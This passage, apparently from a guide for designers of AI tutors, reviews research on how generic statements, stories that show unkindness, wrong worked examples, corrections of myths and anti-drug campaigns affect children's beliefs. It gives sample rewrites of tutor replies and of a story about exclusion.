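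A classroom teacher can also correct the sentence with a gesture, without changing its words. Qian, Goldin-Meadow and Bian (2025), in *Gesture counteracts gender stereotypes conveyed through subtle linguistic cues*, showed 320 children aged 8 to 11 videos of an actress saying things like "Girls are as good as boys at yuzzing". In the first study, with 160 of the children, those who saw her keep her hands still favoured the standard group on 61% of trials. Those who saw her hold both palms at the same height as she spoke did so on 45% of trials, which is not reliably different from an even split.

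Moving hands might have distracted the children from the words, so in the second study the actress moved her hands for everyone. For half of the other 160 children, she raised one hand higher when she named the standard group. These children favoured that group on 72% of trials, compared with 48% for those who saw level hands, so the height of the hands mattered. Both studies left out children who could not repeat the sentences accurately, 37 in all according to Qian and colleagues' supplement, so the effect on a pupil who skims a reply may be smaller.

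An AI tutor that works in text cannot gesture, so it has to rely on its wording. An equals sign is apparently not enough, since the mathematics summary that left 71% of adults favouring boys had the headline "Girls = Boys at Math".

### Whether readers can reject the implied message

Psychologists have often treated effects like this as a failure of reasoning, because the two versions of the sentence are logically equivalent. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* that the reader is instead making a sensible inference about why the writer chose one version over the other, and can then accept or reject that inference.

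In one experiment, 597 American adults read the mathematics summary in one of its two subject-complement versions, "girls do as well as boys" or "boys do as well as girls", and said which sex they thought was naturally more skilled. They then copied out the part of the summary that had influenced them most and anything else that had contributed. The wording had a large effect among the 29% who cited none of the comparisons. In this group, 77% of those who read "girls do as well as boys" chose boys, compared with 35% of those who read the reverse (odds ratio 6.31). Among participants who cited a comparison, the figures were 51% and 29% (odds ratio 2.55).

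Holmes and colleagues found that people who were good at inferring a writer's beliefs from wording were more likely to go along with the stereotype than careless readers were. They described a journalist who believes that one invented people, the Arigans, run better than another, the Balurians, but who has to report that both did equally well. Participants then judged whether the journalist would write that Balurians are as good as Arigans or that Arigans are as good as Balurians. Those who had chosen the standard group in the mathematics task got 80% of such questions right, compared with 70% for the rest.

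People who cited the comparisons did about as well on the journalist questions as people who did not. Holmes and colleagues therefore think many of those who cited them noticed the implied message and discounted it because they recognised the stereotype. If so, citing should make no difference when there is no stereotype to recognise. They repeated the experiment with children from Wyoming and Montana, whom other Americans had rated about equal at mathematics. Participants chose Montana 65% of the time when it was the standard and 43% when it was not, and the effect was similar whether or not they cited the comparisons.

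Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for discounting is indirect. Participants explained their answers only after giving them, and the researchers could not randomly assign who would cite a sentence. A better test would be to give readers a reason to distrust the writer and see whether the effect shrinks.

Even if Holmes and colleagues are right, being able to reject the message probably protects children less than adults. A seven-year-old who has never heard that boys are better at handstands has no stereotype to be wary of, just as an adult reading about Montana has none. The disagreement about mechanism does not affect the draft, because a sentence that makes neither group the standard removes both the bias and the inference.

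### What a statement about one group implies about another

A generic statement makes a claim about a whole kind without giving a number, such as "boys play with trucks". It is unclear how many members have to fit the claim. Rothermund and Deutsch (2025), in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, point out that people accept "Birds lay eggs", although fewer than half of birds do, and reject "Germans are right-handed", although most Germans are. One reason may be that laying eggs sets birds apart, whereas right-handedness does not set Germans apart. In experiments with invented sea creatures, Rothermund and Deutsch found that participants accepted a generic statement more readily when the trait distinguished one kind from the other, but only for the kind they had learned about second.

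If speakers use generics for traits that set a group apart, a child has reason to think that other groups lack the trait. Moty and Rhodes (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Things We Say*, found that children draw this conclusion from about age four and a half, and more strongly as they get older. In their experiments with two invented groups, Zarpies and Gorps, children who heard that "Zarpies are good at painting pictures" inferred that Gorps were not, although nobody had said anything about Gorps. A matched statement about one Zarpie did not have this effect.

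Much like the preschoolers with the squeaking toy, the children reasoned that a speaker who knew both groups could paint would have said so. When the speaker knew nothing about the groups, children no longer reliably drew the conclusion. Warren, the editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, noted that these experiments did not show what children conclude about real boys and girls. Using invented groups kept existing stereotypes from affecting the result, but it left open how the inference combines with what a child already believes.

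An experiment summarised by New America, an American think tank, used real boys and girls and measured their performance rather than their beliefs. Children played a game, and before a harder second round some heard that the other sex was good at it (girls, for example, heard "Boys are good at this game"). These children's scores fell by an average of 12.8%, compared with 2.9% for children who heard nothing. Scores stayed about the same for children who heard that one other child was good at the game.

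### Whether children conclude that a trait is inborn

Many psychologists worry less about the content of a generic than about the kind of group it seems to describe. Essentialism is the belief that the members of a group share a fixed inner nature that makes them what they are. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, argue that a child who hears any generic about girls takes it as a sign that girls are a natural kind, as tigers are. If they are right, even a positive generic such as "Girls are great at math" could strengthen the essentialist idea that girls are fundamentally different from boys.

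One experiment in the review tried to prevent essentialist beliefs by explaining what caused a group's trait. Some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they learn to paint stripes in it, and others heard the same about one particular Zarpie. Those who heard the generic version were more likely to see the group's features as innate and inflexible, even though they had just been told that the stripes were paint. In another experiment, two speakers disagreed about whether Zarpies have striped hair. Children formed more essentialist beliefs when the second speaker replied "No they don't!" than when the second speaker said that only this Zarpie had striped hair. Contradicting a generic statement with another generic therefore leaves part of the harm in place, which matters when a tutor corrects a pupil who has typed one.

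There is similar evidence from ordinary conversation. Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their 3- to 5-year-old children. The more generics the parents used, the more the children believed in fixed gender differences and in stereotypes. This held even for generics that went against a stereotype, such as "Girls are good at soccer too!"

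These results are correlational. Parents who see gender as a deep difference may use more generics and also pass on that view in other ways, such as through the toys they buy. Rhodes and colleagues report that parents used more generics about a group after researchers led them to think of it in essentialist terms. A child who often talks about what girls and boys do may also prompt a parent to use more generics. The experiments with invented groups help rule out these explanations, but they do not show how much one more generic about girls affects a child who has already heard thousands.

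In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) dispute that generics lead children to assume that a group has a fixed nature. They told 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented people called Vawnsies. Half heard generics about biology, such as that Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk, and half heard generics about culture, such as that Vawnsies believe fish talk to God. The researchers then asked the children whether a baby born to a Vawnsie woman and raised by an American woman would grow up with the Vawnsie traits.

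The 4- and 5-year-olds said the baby would have the traits only 38% of the time, so they explained the traits by upbringing more than by nature. Their answers did not depend on which kind of generic they had heard. The 6- and 7-year-olds said the baby would have them 69% of the time after hearing biological generics and 23% of the time after hearing cultural ones. Children of all ages still thought the traits belonged to the group. For instance, they usually said yes when asked whether someone had freckled feet because he was a Vawnsie.

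The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. All the children in Noyes and Keil's study heard generics before the question about the baby. No comparison group heard only about individual Vawnsies, so the study cannot show whether generics raised the share of inborn answers to 38% from a lower level. Rhodes and colleagues also object to judging essentialism by one question, because a child can think that a group's traits come from upbringing and still think that everyone in the group has them and cannot change. Noyes and Keil say that gender may be special, since children in many cultures assume it is natural. Their reassuring result is therefore weakest for the sentences about girls and boys that a tutor is most likely to write.

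Philosophers also disagree about whether to avoid generics. According to Rhodes and colleagues, Saul argues in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* that statements such as "Boys play with dolls too" are valuable because they challenge stereotypes. The experiments support caution with young children more than with teenagers, because adults pay more attention to what a generic implies about causes.

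### Why an AI tutor's generics may carry extra weight

Children's conclusions depend partly on how much they think the speaker knows. In *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs*, Stephenson, Moran and colleagues (2025) had children aged 5 to 9 hear about Zarpies from a narrator who was either a longtime resident of the Zarpies' town or a hesitant newcomer. When questions immediately followed each description, generics from the resident roughly tripled the odds of an essentialist answer compared with statements about one Zarpie, while generics from the newcomer had no significant effect. When the questions came only at the end, generics had a small effect whoever the narrator was.

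Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the children remembered the sentences but forgot who said them. If that is correct, a notice that the tutor can make mistakes would protect a child for a few minutes at most, while the child would go on remembering the generic statement.

Language models also tend to produce generics when their source material does not. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models they analysed in detail most often broadened a finding by turning a claim with a number into a generic. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request.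 Peters and Chin-Yee collected the last summaries in March 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

### Rewriting three sentences

The rewriting procedure has three steps: swapping the groups to find the assumptions in the sentence, replacing the group with individuals where possible, and using "equally good" where the pupil has asked about the groups. Different studies support different steps, and none tested the whole procedure.

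The developer first has to find the generic sentences, and grammar alone is not enough to identify them. "Birds lay eggs" is generic, but "Birds are singing outside my window" is not. A language model can help. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used one to flag answers that attribute lasting traits to a whole group. Two people checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 71% of the positive labels and at least 98% of the negative ones. A filter like this would therefore send some harmless replies for rewriting but miss few generics. The study used questions from Reddit about seven countries, so a developer would have to check the filter again on lessons for children.

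| Draft | With the groups swapped | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't worry, girls are just as good as boys at math." | "Don't worry, boys are just as good as girls at math." | "Your first two steps are right. Let's look at the third." |
| "Girls make great engineers too!" | "Boys make great engineers too!" | "Amina designs bridges, and Tom checks that they will hold. They both use the physics you're learning now." |
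| "Black children went to worse schools." | "White children went to better schools." | "In 1960, six-year-old Ruby Bridges became the first Black child at her school in New Orleans. Officials had kept Black children out. That was unfair, because skin colour has nothing to do with learning to read." |

The first draft answers a girl who is stuck on fractions and has typed "I'm bad at this". With the groups swapped, the sentence would reassure a boy who felt behind the girls, which shows that the original treats her as behind the boys. The swap is only a test. The tutor should not send the swapped version, because in Chestnut and Markman's experiment the swapped wording shifted the stereotype on to the other sex. The girl had not mentioned boys, so the best reply leaves them out.

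If the pupil had asked "Are boys better at math?", leaving boys out of the answer would dodge her question. The tutor could then say "No, girls and boys do equally well" and describe the seven million test scores. This is still a generic statement about both sexes. Chestnut and Markman measured which sex people thought more talented, but not whether "equally well" made the sexes seem like different kinds of people. Rhodes and colleagues' account predicts that it might, which is a reason to say it only to pupils who ask. Adding "most" or "many" would probably not help, because young children often remember such statements as generics.

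In the second draft, "too" reveals the assumption. The swapped version sounds odd because nobody doubts that boys can be engineers. Benitez and colleagues suggest praising one girl instead of girls in general, but a pupil could then decide that Amina is an exception. Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, reports that people tend to describe behaviour that goes against a stereotype in more concrete terms, and that listeners then see it as less typical of the group. The tutor can reduce that risk by including several women over a unit and describing them in the same way as the men, without surprise. The rewrite also describes what the two of them do instead of calling them engineers by nature. *Maladaptive but malleable*, which describes studies of 872 children aged 4 and 5, found that language presenting scientists as a special kind of person contributed to stereotypes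 about gender and science, and that small changes of wording durably disrupted them.

"Equally good" doesn't work for the third draft, because the lesson is about inequality. The draft is true but gives no cause, so a child has to supply one and may decide that something about Black children led to the worse schools. Swapping the groups would still leave out the cause. Rhodes and colleagues advise against avoiding such subjects, since children left to explain inequalities by themselves often attribute them to fixed differences. They recommend giving a specific example with an explicit outside cause. They say an adult should also explain why the arrangement was unfair, because children are somewhat more inclined than adults to justify it.

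One girl's story does not show how widespread segregation was. The tutor could add that many schools in the South had the same rule, which makes a general claim about schools rather than about Black children. Nobody appears to have tested this change, and a developer should not test it on a language model in place of children. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) warns that a model may agree with people about generics without reasoning as they do. It is better to ask a few children why Ruby Bridges was the first, and to rewrite the passage again if their answers are about her instead of the officials.

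## Showing bad behaviour, mistakes or myths in order to correct them

Many lessons show something wrong before they correct it. A story about kindness opens with children being unkind, a mathematics tutor sets out a mistaken solution before the correct one, and an article on vaccines states a myth before refuting it. The lesson is meant to teach only the correction, but learners also see the error and may learn that. Young children often miss the correction in a story because they have to work out for themselves that it is one. Corrections work better when they explain explicitly what was wrong and why. Warnings about drugs and sex have the same structure, but they raise enough other problems to need their own section.

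### Educational programmes and unkindness

Relational aggression is harm done through friendships, such as leaving someone out or threatening to stop being their friend. *Evaluating the effect of educational media exposure on aggression in early childhood* (Ostrov, Gentile and Mullins, 2013) studied it in 38 American preschoolers with an average age of about three and a half. Parents estimated how many hours a day their child spent on television, films and games, and rated how educational these were. The researchers multiplied the two answers to get an exposure score. In the autumn, and again about four months later, observers watched each child play for a total of 80 minutes and teachers filled in a questionnaire.

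Children with higher exposure scores became more relationally aggressive over those months, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34 for the observers' counts and 0.25 for the teachers' ratings. A coefficient of 0.34 means that, of two children alike in age, sex, family background and earlier aggression, the one with an exposure score one standard deviation higher would end up about a third of a standard deviation more aggressive. Parents of 27 of the children also rated them more than two years after the study began, and the coefficient for those ratings was 0.49. Exposure did not significantly predict hitting or kicking on any of the three measures.

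Ostrov told Iowa State University that the most common behaviours included saying "You can't come to my birthday party" and shutting another child out of a game. Ostrov and colleagues think children learn these tactics from the programmes. Characters in educational shows often fall out and are unkind for most of an episode, then make up at the end. A three-year-old has trouble connecting the end of a plot with its beginning, so may remember the threat about the party without seeing that the ending was meant to condemn it.

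The study gives only weak support to this explanation. Nobody measured how much relational aggression the programmes contained. The exposure score also rises with the number of hours watched, so it cannot separate the effect of educational content from that of television in general. Before the statistical adjustments, the correlation between exposure and later relational aggression was 0.21 for the observers and 0.01 for the teachers, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The teachers' result therefore depends on the adjustments, which are unreliable with so few children. Families who rely heavily on television may also differ in ways the researchers did not record.

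A much larger study, *Early exposure to aggressive and prosocial television content* (Swit, Gath and colleagues, 2026), did not find the pattern. It followed 5,338 children in New Zealand from age 2 to age 8 and counted aggressive and kind acts in 22 programmes that the children watched most. Two-year-olds who watched more aggressive programmes had more conduct problems and more trouble with other children, but the mixture of aggression and kindness in a child's favourite programmes did not predict any outcome, either at age 2 or later. This does not settle the matter, because the mothers answered general questions about behaviour and friendships, not about relational aggression, and counting acts does not show whether the kindness came only at the end.

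Other research links programmes that show kindness to kinder behaviour in viewers. *Positive Effects of Television on Social Behavior* (Mares, 1996) combined 39 sources and found an average effect size of 0.28 for programmes that showed behaviour such as sharing and self-control, compared with other content or none. A later analysis of 72 studies, which Swit and colleagues cite, found that people who watched or played more of this kind of media were more helpful and less aggressive.

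These findings fit Ostrov and colleagues' explanation, because many of the programmes in Mares's analysis showed good behaviour directly. Mares found only a few studies of stories in which a conflict comes first, and their results were worse. In one, three-year-olds became less cooperative after watching *Sesame Street* segments in which characters quarrelled and then settled the quarrel. In another, a superhero cartoon that mixed good and bad deeds led to more aggression than either kind of deed alone.

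### Whether it helps to discuss a programme

Parents who talk to their children about what they watch may weaken its effect. Linder and Werner (2012), in *Relationally Aggressive Media Exposure and Children’s Normative Beliefs*, asked 103 American children in grades 3 to 6 how often characters in their favourite show and film used relational aggression, such as spreading rumours or giving others the silent treatment. They also asked the children whether such behaviour was all right, for example telling friends not to be friends with someone. They were able to question about 50 of the children again a year later. By then, children who had seen more relational aggression approved of it more, but only if their parents seldom discussed programmes with them. The favourites were mostly ordinary entertainment. Parents who discuss television probably also discuss friendships, so the conversations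 about programmes may not explain the whole difference.

Mares describes an experiment that gives better evidence. Children at preschools for poor families watched *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, a gentle American programme about feelings and friendship. Watching it alone did not change their behaviour significantly. Children who also got related puppets and books played together more positively, but became more aggressive too. When teachers added activities about the programme, the positive behaviour increased and the aggression did not. But teenagers in a psychiatric institution became more aggressive when staff discussed the themes of similar programmes with them, perhaps because they resented being preached at.

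Watching with someone who says nothing may even make things worse. In *The role of social context during television viewing on children's moral judgments* (2019), 80 Dutch children aged 5 and 6 took part in an experiment with a cartoon about including others. Watching it mostly made no difference, but six-year-olds who watched with a close friend then held more negative beliefs about children who were different. According to LaMonica's student literature review, *Learning Manners or Misbehavior* (2023), the researchers suggested that the silent friend seemed to approve of the characters' unkindness. This result comes from one age group in one small experiment and could be chance. Still, an AI tutor that tells a cruel story and moves on without comment is more like the silent friend than a parent who talks about the story with the child.

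### What moral children find in a story

The best-known example of a misunderstood moral is an episode of the cartoon *Clifford the Big Red Dog*. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *On Kids' TV, Get With the Program*, Clifford and his friends meet a dog with three legs and worry that being near him might make them ill. He tells them he just wants to be friends, and they all become pals. Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta showed the episode to kindergarteners, most of them five years old. Only 19% identified the intended lesson, according to Ostrov and colleagues. Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming* quotes a child who thought the episode was about being careful "not to get sick, not to get germs".

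This is a reasonable reading of what the child saw. The characters talk about illness for much of the story, and five-year-olds often hear real warnings about germs. To find the intended lesson, the child has to realise that the characters were mistaken, that their mistake was unfair to the other dog, and that having three legs stands for any difference between people.

Older children are better at working out a story's lesson, but not reliably so. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* reports that even third-graders, who are about eight, struggle to state the theme of a story, and often choose an answer that merely shares surface details with it. Pelletier and Beatty (2015), in *Children's understanding of Aesop's fables*, tested 172 children from kindergarten to grade 6 and found that they gradually became better at extracting a general lesson. Among 186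 four- and five-year-olds, those who could follow what one person thinks about another person's thoughts understood the fables better.

The subject of the lesson also matters. UC Davis' *Moral Lessons in Children's Television Programs May Require Extra Explanation* describes studies by the psychologist Drew Cingel in which some programmes improved young children's judgments about theft and violence, but lessons about inclusion often failed. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* (Gasser, Dammert and Murphy, 2022) explains that even three-year-olds think hitting is wrong whether or not a teacher allows it, but exclusion is harder because a child has to weigh the harm to the person left out against what the group wants and whom each child likes. A story about exclusion therefore often can't build on a judgment the child already makes, as a story about hitting can.

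Punishing the bad behaviour in a story does not seem to be enough to make the lesson clear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Tales With Positive Outcomes Motivate Kids to Be Honest* describes an experiment by Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues with 268 children aged 3 to 7. An adult told each child not to peek at a toy, then left them alone with it, and most peeked. The adult then read the child a story and asked them to tell the truth. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer, produced no more confessions than "The Tortoise and the Hare". Children who heard about the young George Washington, whose father praises him for admitting that he cut down a cherry tree, were three times more likely to confess. When the researchers gave that story a negative ending, the effect disappeared.

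Pacific Standard's *George Washington Trumps Pinocchio When It Comes to Promoting Honesty in Kids* calls the improvement modest. Both descriptions could be accurate if "three times" refers to the odds of confessing, not the percentage of children who confessed. The Washington story also begins with a bad deed, so such an opening does not by itself spoil a lesson. The story differs from the others by showing the behaviour the adult wants and what happens to a child who does it.

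### Stating the lesson outright

A short explanation can help children who would otherwise miss a story's moral. *Explaining moral lessons in media can help children behave more prosocially* (The California Aggie, 2019) describes an experiment in which Cingel and colleagues added a 30-second clip before an episode of the cartoon *Sofia the First*. Some children saw a general overview of the episode, and others saw an explicit statement of its lesson. The explicit statement most helped children with a weak theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and feelings. These children are also the least able to work out the moral on their own.

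LaMonica describes a similar experiment by Mares and Acosta with 128 children aged 4 to 6. Children who watched an episode of *Arthur* about playing with the opposite sex were less inclusive afterwards than children who watched an unrelated cartoon. This backfire effect did not appear in children who saw the same episode with short explanations added.

Children who understand a story may still not apply its lesson. In another experiment in LaMonica's review, 97 children aged 3 to 5 watched a cartoon about honesty. Those who answered multiple-choice questions on a touchscreen, with feedback, understood better which characters had lied, but they were no better at applying the lesson to a new situation. An AI tutor can easily ask such questions, and a developer could wrongly conclude from correct answers that children will apply the lesson. Realistic characters may help a little. In experiments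 from 2009, children more readily used a solution from a story about a real person than one from a story about a fantasy character.

### Wrong solutions in mathematics

A worked example shows the solution to a problem step by step. In a wrong worked example, the teacher deliberately includes an error that pupils often make, such as thinking that 0.25 is bigger than 0.7 because 25 is bigger than 7.

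In *Using Erroneous Examples to Improve Mathematics Learning with a Web-Based Tutoring System*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) gave 208 American middle school pupils lessons on decimals. One group had to find, explain and correct errors by a fictional pupil, while the other solved equivalent problems and got feedback. The groups did equally well on an immediate test, but a week later the pupils who had corrected errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) repeated the trial with 390 pupils and again found an advantage only on the later test, of 0.33 standard deviations. Pupils in both trials preferred solving problems, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings or an immediate quiz would have missed the benefit.

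Both trials compared correcting errors with solving problems, so they do not show that a wrong solution teaches more than a correct one. Studies that make that comparison disagree. In *The Effectiveness of Using Incorrect Examples to Support Learning about Decimal Magnitude* (Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012), 74 pupils in grades 4 and 5 compared either a wrong solution with a right one, or two right solutions with each other. Those who saw wrong solutions learned more and had fewer misconceptions, regardless of prior knowledge. But in *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (Große and Renkl, 2007), a study of learning probability, wrong examples helped only learners who already knew a fair amount, and the others did better with correct examples alone. *The Impact of Incorrect Examples on Learning Fractions* (Heemsoth and Heinze, 2014) reported much the same for sixth-graders.

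How a lesson presents the error may explain part of the disagreement. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's pupils saw the right solution next to the wrong one. Große and Renkl's weaker learners did better when the lesson highlighted the errors than when they had to find them themselves. A beginner who cannot tell which step is wrong is in much the same position as the five-year-old watching *Clifford*.

The evidence is less clear on what the tutor should ask pupils to do with an error. In the successful decimal trials, pupils had to explain and correct each error, but no group saw the errors without these prompts, so the trials cannot show how much the prompts contributed. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) pooled 55 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*. Worked examples had larger effects in studies that used only correct examples, and smaller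 effects in studies that asked pupils to explain the examples to themselves. The studies also differed in pupils and topics, so these results do not prove that incorrect examples or requests for explanation do harm.

An AI tutor should therefore start beginners with correct examples. Once the pupil can solve a few problems, the tutor can introduce a common error, say that it is an error, point to the wrong step and ask why it fails. It should attribute the error to an invented pupil and keep the correct solution on the screen. The exercise is safe because the tutor labels the error, which a tutor fails to do when it agrees with a pupil's own mistake (see the section on testing).

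### Whether correcting a myth strengthens it

For about a decade, many educators and journalists believed that correcting a false claim could make people believe it more. One source of this idea was *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which American students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added a correction citing an official report that had found none. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely than those who did not to say that Iraq had had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that this happened because people defend beliefs they care about by thinking of arguments for them.

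In a study that was widely cited but never published in full, Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz gave people a leaflet that listed myths and facts about flu vaccination. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered some of the myths as facts. The researchers reasoned that repeating a myth makes it familiar, and that people take familiar claims to be true. The first edition of *The Debunking Handbook* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2011) therefore advised writers to avoid mentioning the myth if they could.

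Studies have found little evidence that correcting a false belief strengthens it, or that repeating the belief in the correction does harm. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, found that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim than when they avoided it, apparently because readers need to know which belief to change.

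Repeating a myth to correct it might still be risky for people who have never heard it, which would matter for children. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested this with 1,718 people in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* A week after reading a correction of an unfamiliar claim, people on the whole did not believe the claim more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. Nearly all this research used adults, however, and a seven-year-old may be worse than an adult at remembering that a claim was corrected.

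Corrections can also fail without backfiring. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read that a warehouse fire had started near a cupboard containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint or gas when explaining the smoke. They did this less when the story gave another cause, such as arson. If a tutor only says "that's not true", the pupil has no other explanation and may keep using the myth.

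The 2020 edition of *The Debunking Handbook*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, no longer advises against mentioning a myth when correcting it. It recommends stating the fact, mentioning the myth once with a warning that it is false, explaining why it misleads, and repeating the fact. If a pupil asks whether people use only 10% of their brains, a tutor could reply: "You use all of your brain, though not every part is equally active at once. The 10% figure is a myth. Scans show activity throughout the brain, and damage to almost any part of it causes problems. So you use your whole brain, not just 10% of it."

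The order probably matters less than the content. *Correction Format Has a Limited Role When Debunking Misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found little difference between correction formats, as long as the correction had the key ingredients. Starting with the fact still makes sense in a chat, because a pupil may read only the first line. Science textbooks use the same ingredients in refutation texts, which state a common misconception, reject it and explain the correct idea. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) pooled 44 comparisons and found that these texts improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations compared with ordinary texts.

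### Rewriting a story about exclusion

A good correction names the error and explains it, which stories about exclusion often leave to the child. Suppose a parent asks an AI tutor for a story to teach a five-year-old not to leave others out, and it produces this invented draft:

> Priya wanted to play in the den that Leo and Ella had built. "You can't come in," said Leo. "This den is only for people with red shoes," said Ella. Priya looked down at her blue shoes. Leo whispered something to Ella, and they both giggled. Priya asked again. "If you don't go away, you can't come to my party," said Ella. Leo pulled the blanket across the door. Priya sat by the fence on her own until the bell rang. The next day Leo said sorry. Ella said sorry too. Then they all played together in the den.

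Of the twelve sentences, one sets the scene, eight show the exclusion and three show the repair. Television has similar proportions. Cingel told UC Davis that in twelve minutes of a programme, children often see nine minutes of exclusion or some other problem and three minutes or less of the solution. The draft also makes the cruelty easier to copy than the kindness. A child could use the rule about red shoes or the threat about the party the next morning, but learns nothing about how to let someone into a game that has already started. A version of the same length could read:

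> This story is about making room for someone who wants to play. Leo and Ella had built a den, and Priya wanted to come in. Leo said there was no room. Priya felt sad because she wanted to play. Ella saw her face and said, "We can make room." Leo moved the cushions to one side. Ella held up the blanket so Priya could crawl in. "I'm sorry I said there was no room," said Leo. Priya used a scarf to make a curtain. Leo shone his torch through it and made the den glow red. Then Sam came over, and Priya moved up to make room for him too. When someone wants to join your game, you can make room for them.

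Two sentences now show the exclusion and seven show the repair. The first and last sentences state the lesson, and one more sets the scene. The characters are ordinary children, and they have fun because they let Priya in, much as the young Washington earns praise by confessing. Sam's arrival shows that the rule applies to others besides Priya.

A story should state its lesson first and give more space to the repair than to the cruelty, because children tend to focus on the behaviour they see for most of a programme, according to *Making the moral of the story stick* (Cingel, Snyder and colleagues, 2024). Stating the lesson has better support, since experiments have directly tested adding explanations. None of the experiments described here varied only the share of a story given to cruelty, so the advice to give more space to the repair rests on Cingel's explanation and on common sense.

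The rule suits young children who need to learn what to do. A child who has just been left out may need a story that spends longer on how that feels, to recognise their own experience in it. Teenagers can learn from a story that leaves the conflict unresolved. Gasser and colleagues describe an approach in which pupils debate ambiguous stories with one another. A tutor that stated the moral in the first sentence would leave them little to debate.

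## Warning about drugs, pregnancy and other risks

A warning is harder to write than a correction of a myth, such as the idea that people use only part of their brains, because the behaviour it warns about really happens. A tutor cannot truthfully say that nobody takes drugs, so a warning about drugs gives pupils some idea of how many people take them, and teenagers care a good deal about what other teenagers do. Some prevention programmes seem to have made young people more likely to do what the programmes were meant to prevent, although the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest.

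### An advertising campaign against marijuana

Between 1998 and 2004, the US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which tried to keep people aged 9 to 18 off illegal drugs. The goal was for each of them to see about 2.5 advertisements a week. Some taught ways to refuse drugs or showed the benefits of a life without them, and others showed the harm drugs do, for example to school results.

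*The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises the evaluation that Congress required. Interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of young people in four rounds between 1999 and 2004, starting with 8,117 and ending with 5,126. A laptop played recent campaign advertisements, and the young people said how often they had seen each one. Among those who had not used marijuana, the researchers compared young people who remembered many advertisements with those who remembered few, adjusting for many other differences, including school results and friends' drug use.

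Most of the analyses showed no effect. Marijuana use was about as common in 2004 as in 2000, and young people who had seen more advertisements did not hold stronger anti-drug views at the time. The worrying results appeared when the researchers compared exposure in one round with answers in the next. Of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% later said they would definitely not use marijuana in the coming year, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more.

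In the full report, *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006) measured the relationship between exposure to the advertisements and later intention to avoid marijuana with a statistic called gamma, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. Gamma was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.01. This means that when two young people differ both in how many advertisements they saw and in how firmly they intend to avoid marijuana, the one who saw more has the weaker intention 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% if advertisements made no difference. The figure combines all the rounds, but the effect came almost entirely from the first two, for which gamma was −0.16, and gamma was close to zero between later rounds.

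A single small result like this could be luck, especially since the evaluators tested two measures of exposure against six outcomes. But all 12 combined results were in the unfavourable direction, and three were statistically significant. The 12 results are not independent evidence, because they come from the same young people, but they make it very hard to argue that the campaign worked.

The evaluators found no overall effect of the advertisements on whether young people started using marijuana. In one comparison, between interviews in early 2003 and early 2004, those who had seen more advertisements were more likely to start (gamma 0.19). This result depends partly on an unusually low rate of starting among those who had seen almost none, which the evaluators could not explain.

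### How a warning could make drug use look normal

Orwin and colleagues suggest that the advertisements also implied that many young people use marijuana. A government does not normally spend heavily on warning children about something few of them do, so a child who keeps seeing the warnings may conclude that marijuana use is common. This is another case of implicature, and it could happen even if every advertisement were accurate.

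The evaluators thought of this explanation after the first unfavourable results and then looked for evidence of it. In the next round, 62.7% of young people who had seen less than one advertisement a month believed that few other kids used marijuana regularly, compared with 53.5% of those who had seen 12 or more. Young people who thought that at least some of their peers used it regularly were more than twice as likely to start within a year (21% compared with 9%). The campaign had planned advertisements saying that most kids do not use drugs, but very few had gone out by mid-2003.

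Each step in this explanation rests on a correlation. A teenager whose friends smoke marijuana has good reason to think it is common, and also has more chances to try it. A teenager who is curious about drugs may remember anti-drug advertisements better. Statistical adjustments reduce these problems but do not remove them, because the campaign ran on national television and researchers could not randomly choose which American children saw it. Scheier (2010) reanalysed the campaign's effects and found different results from the earlier reports. The second message is a plausible explanation for a small effect that may not be real.

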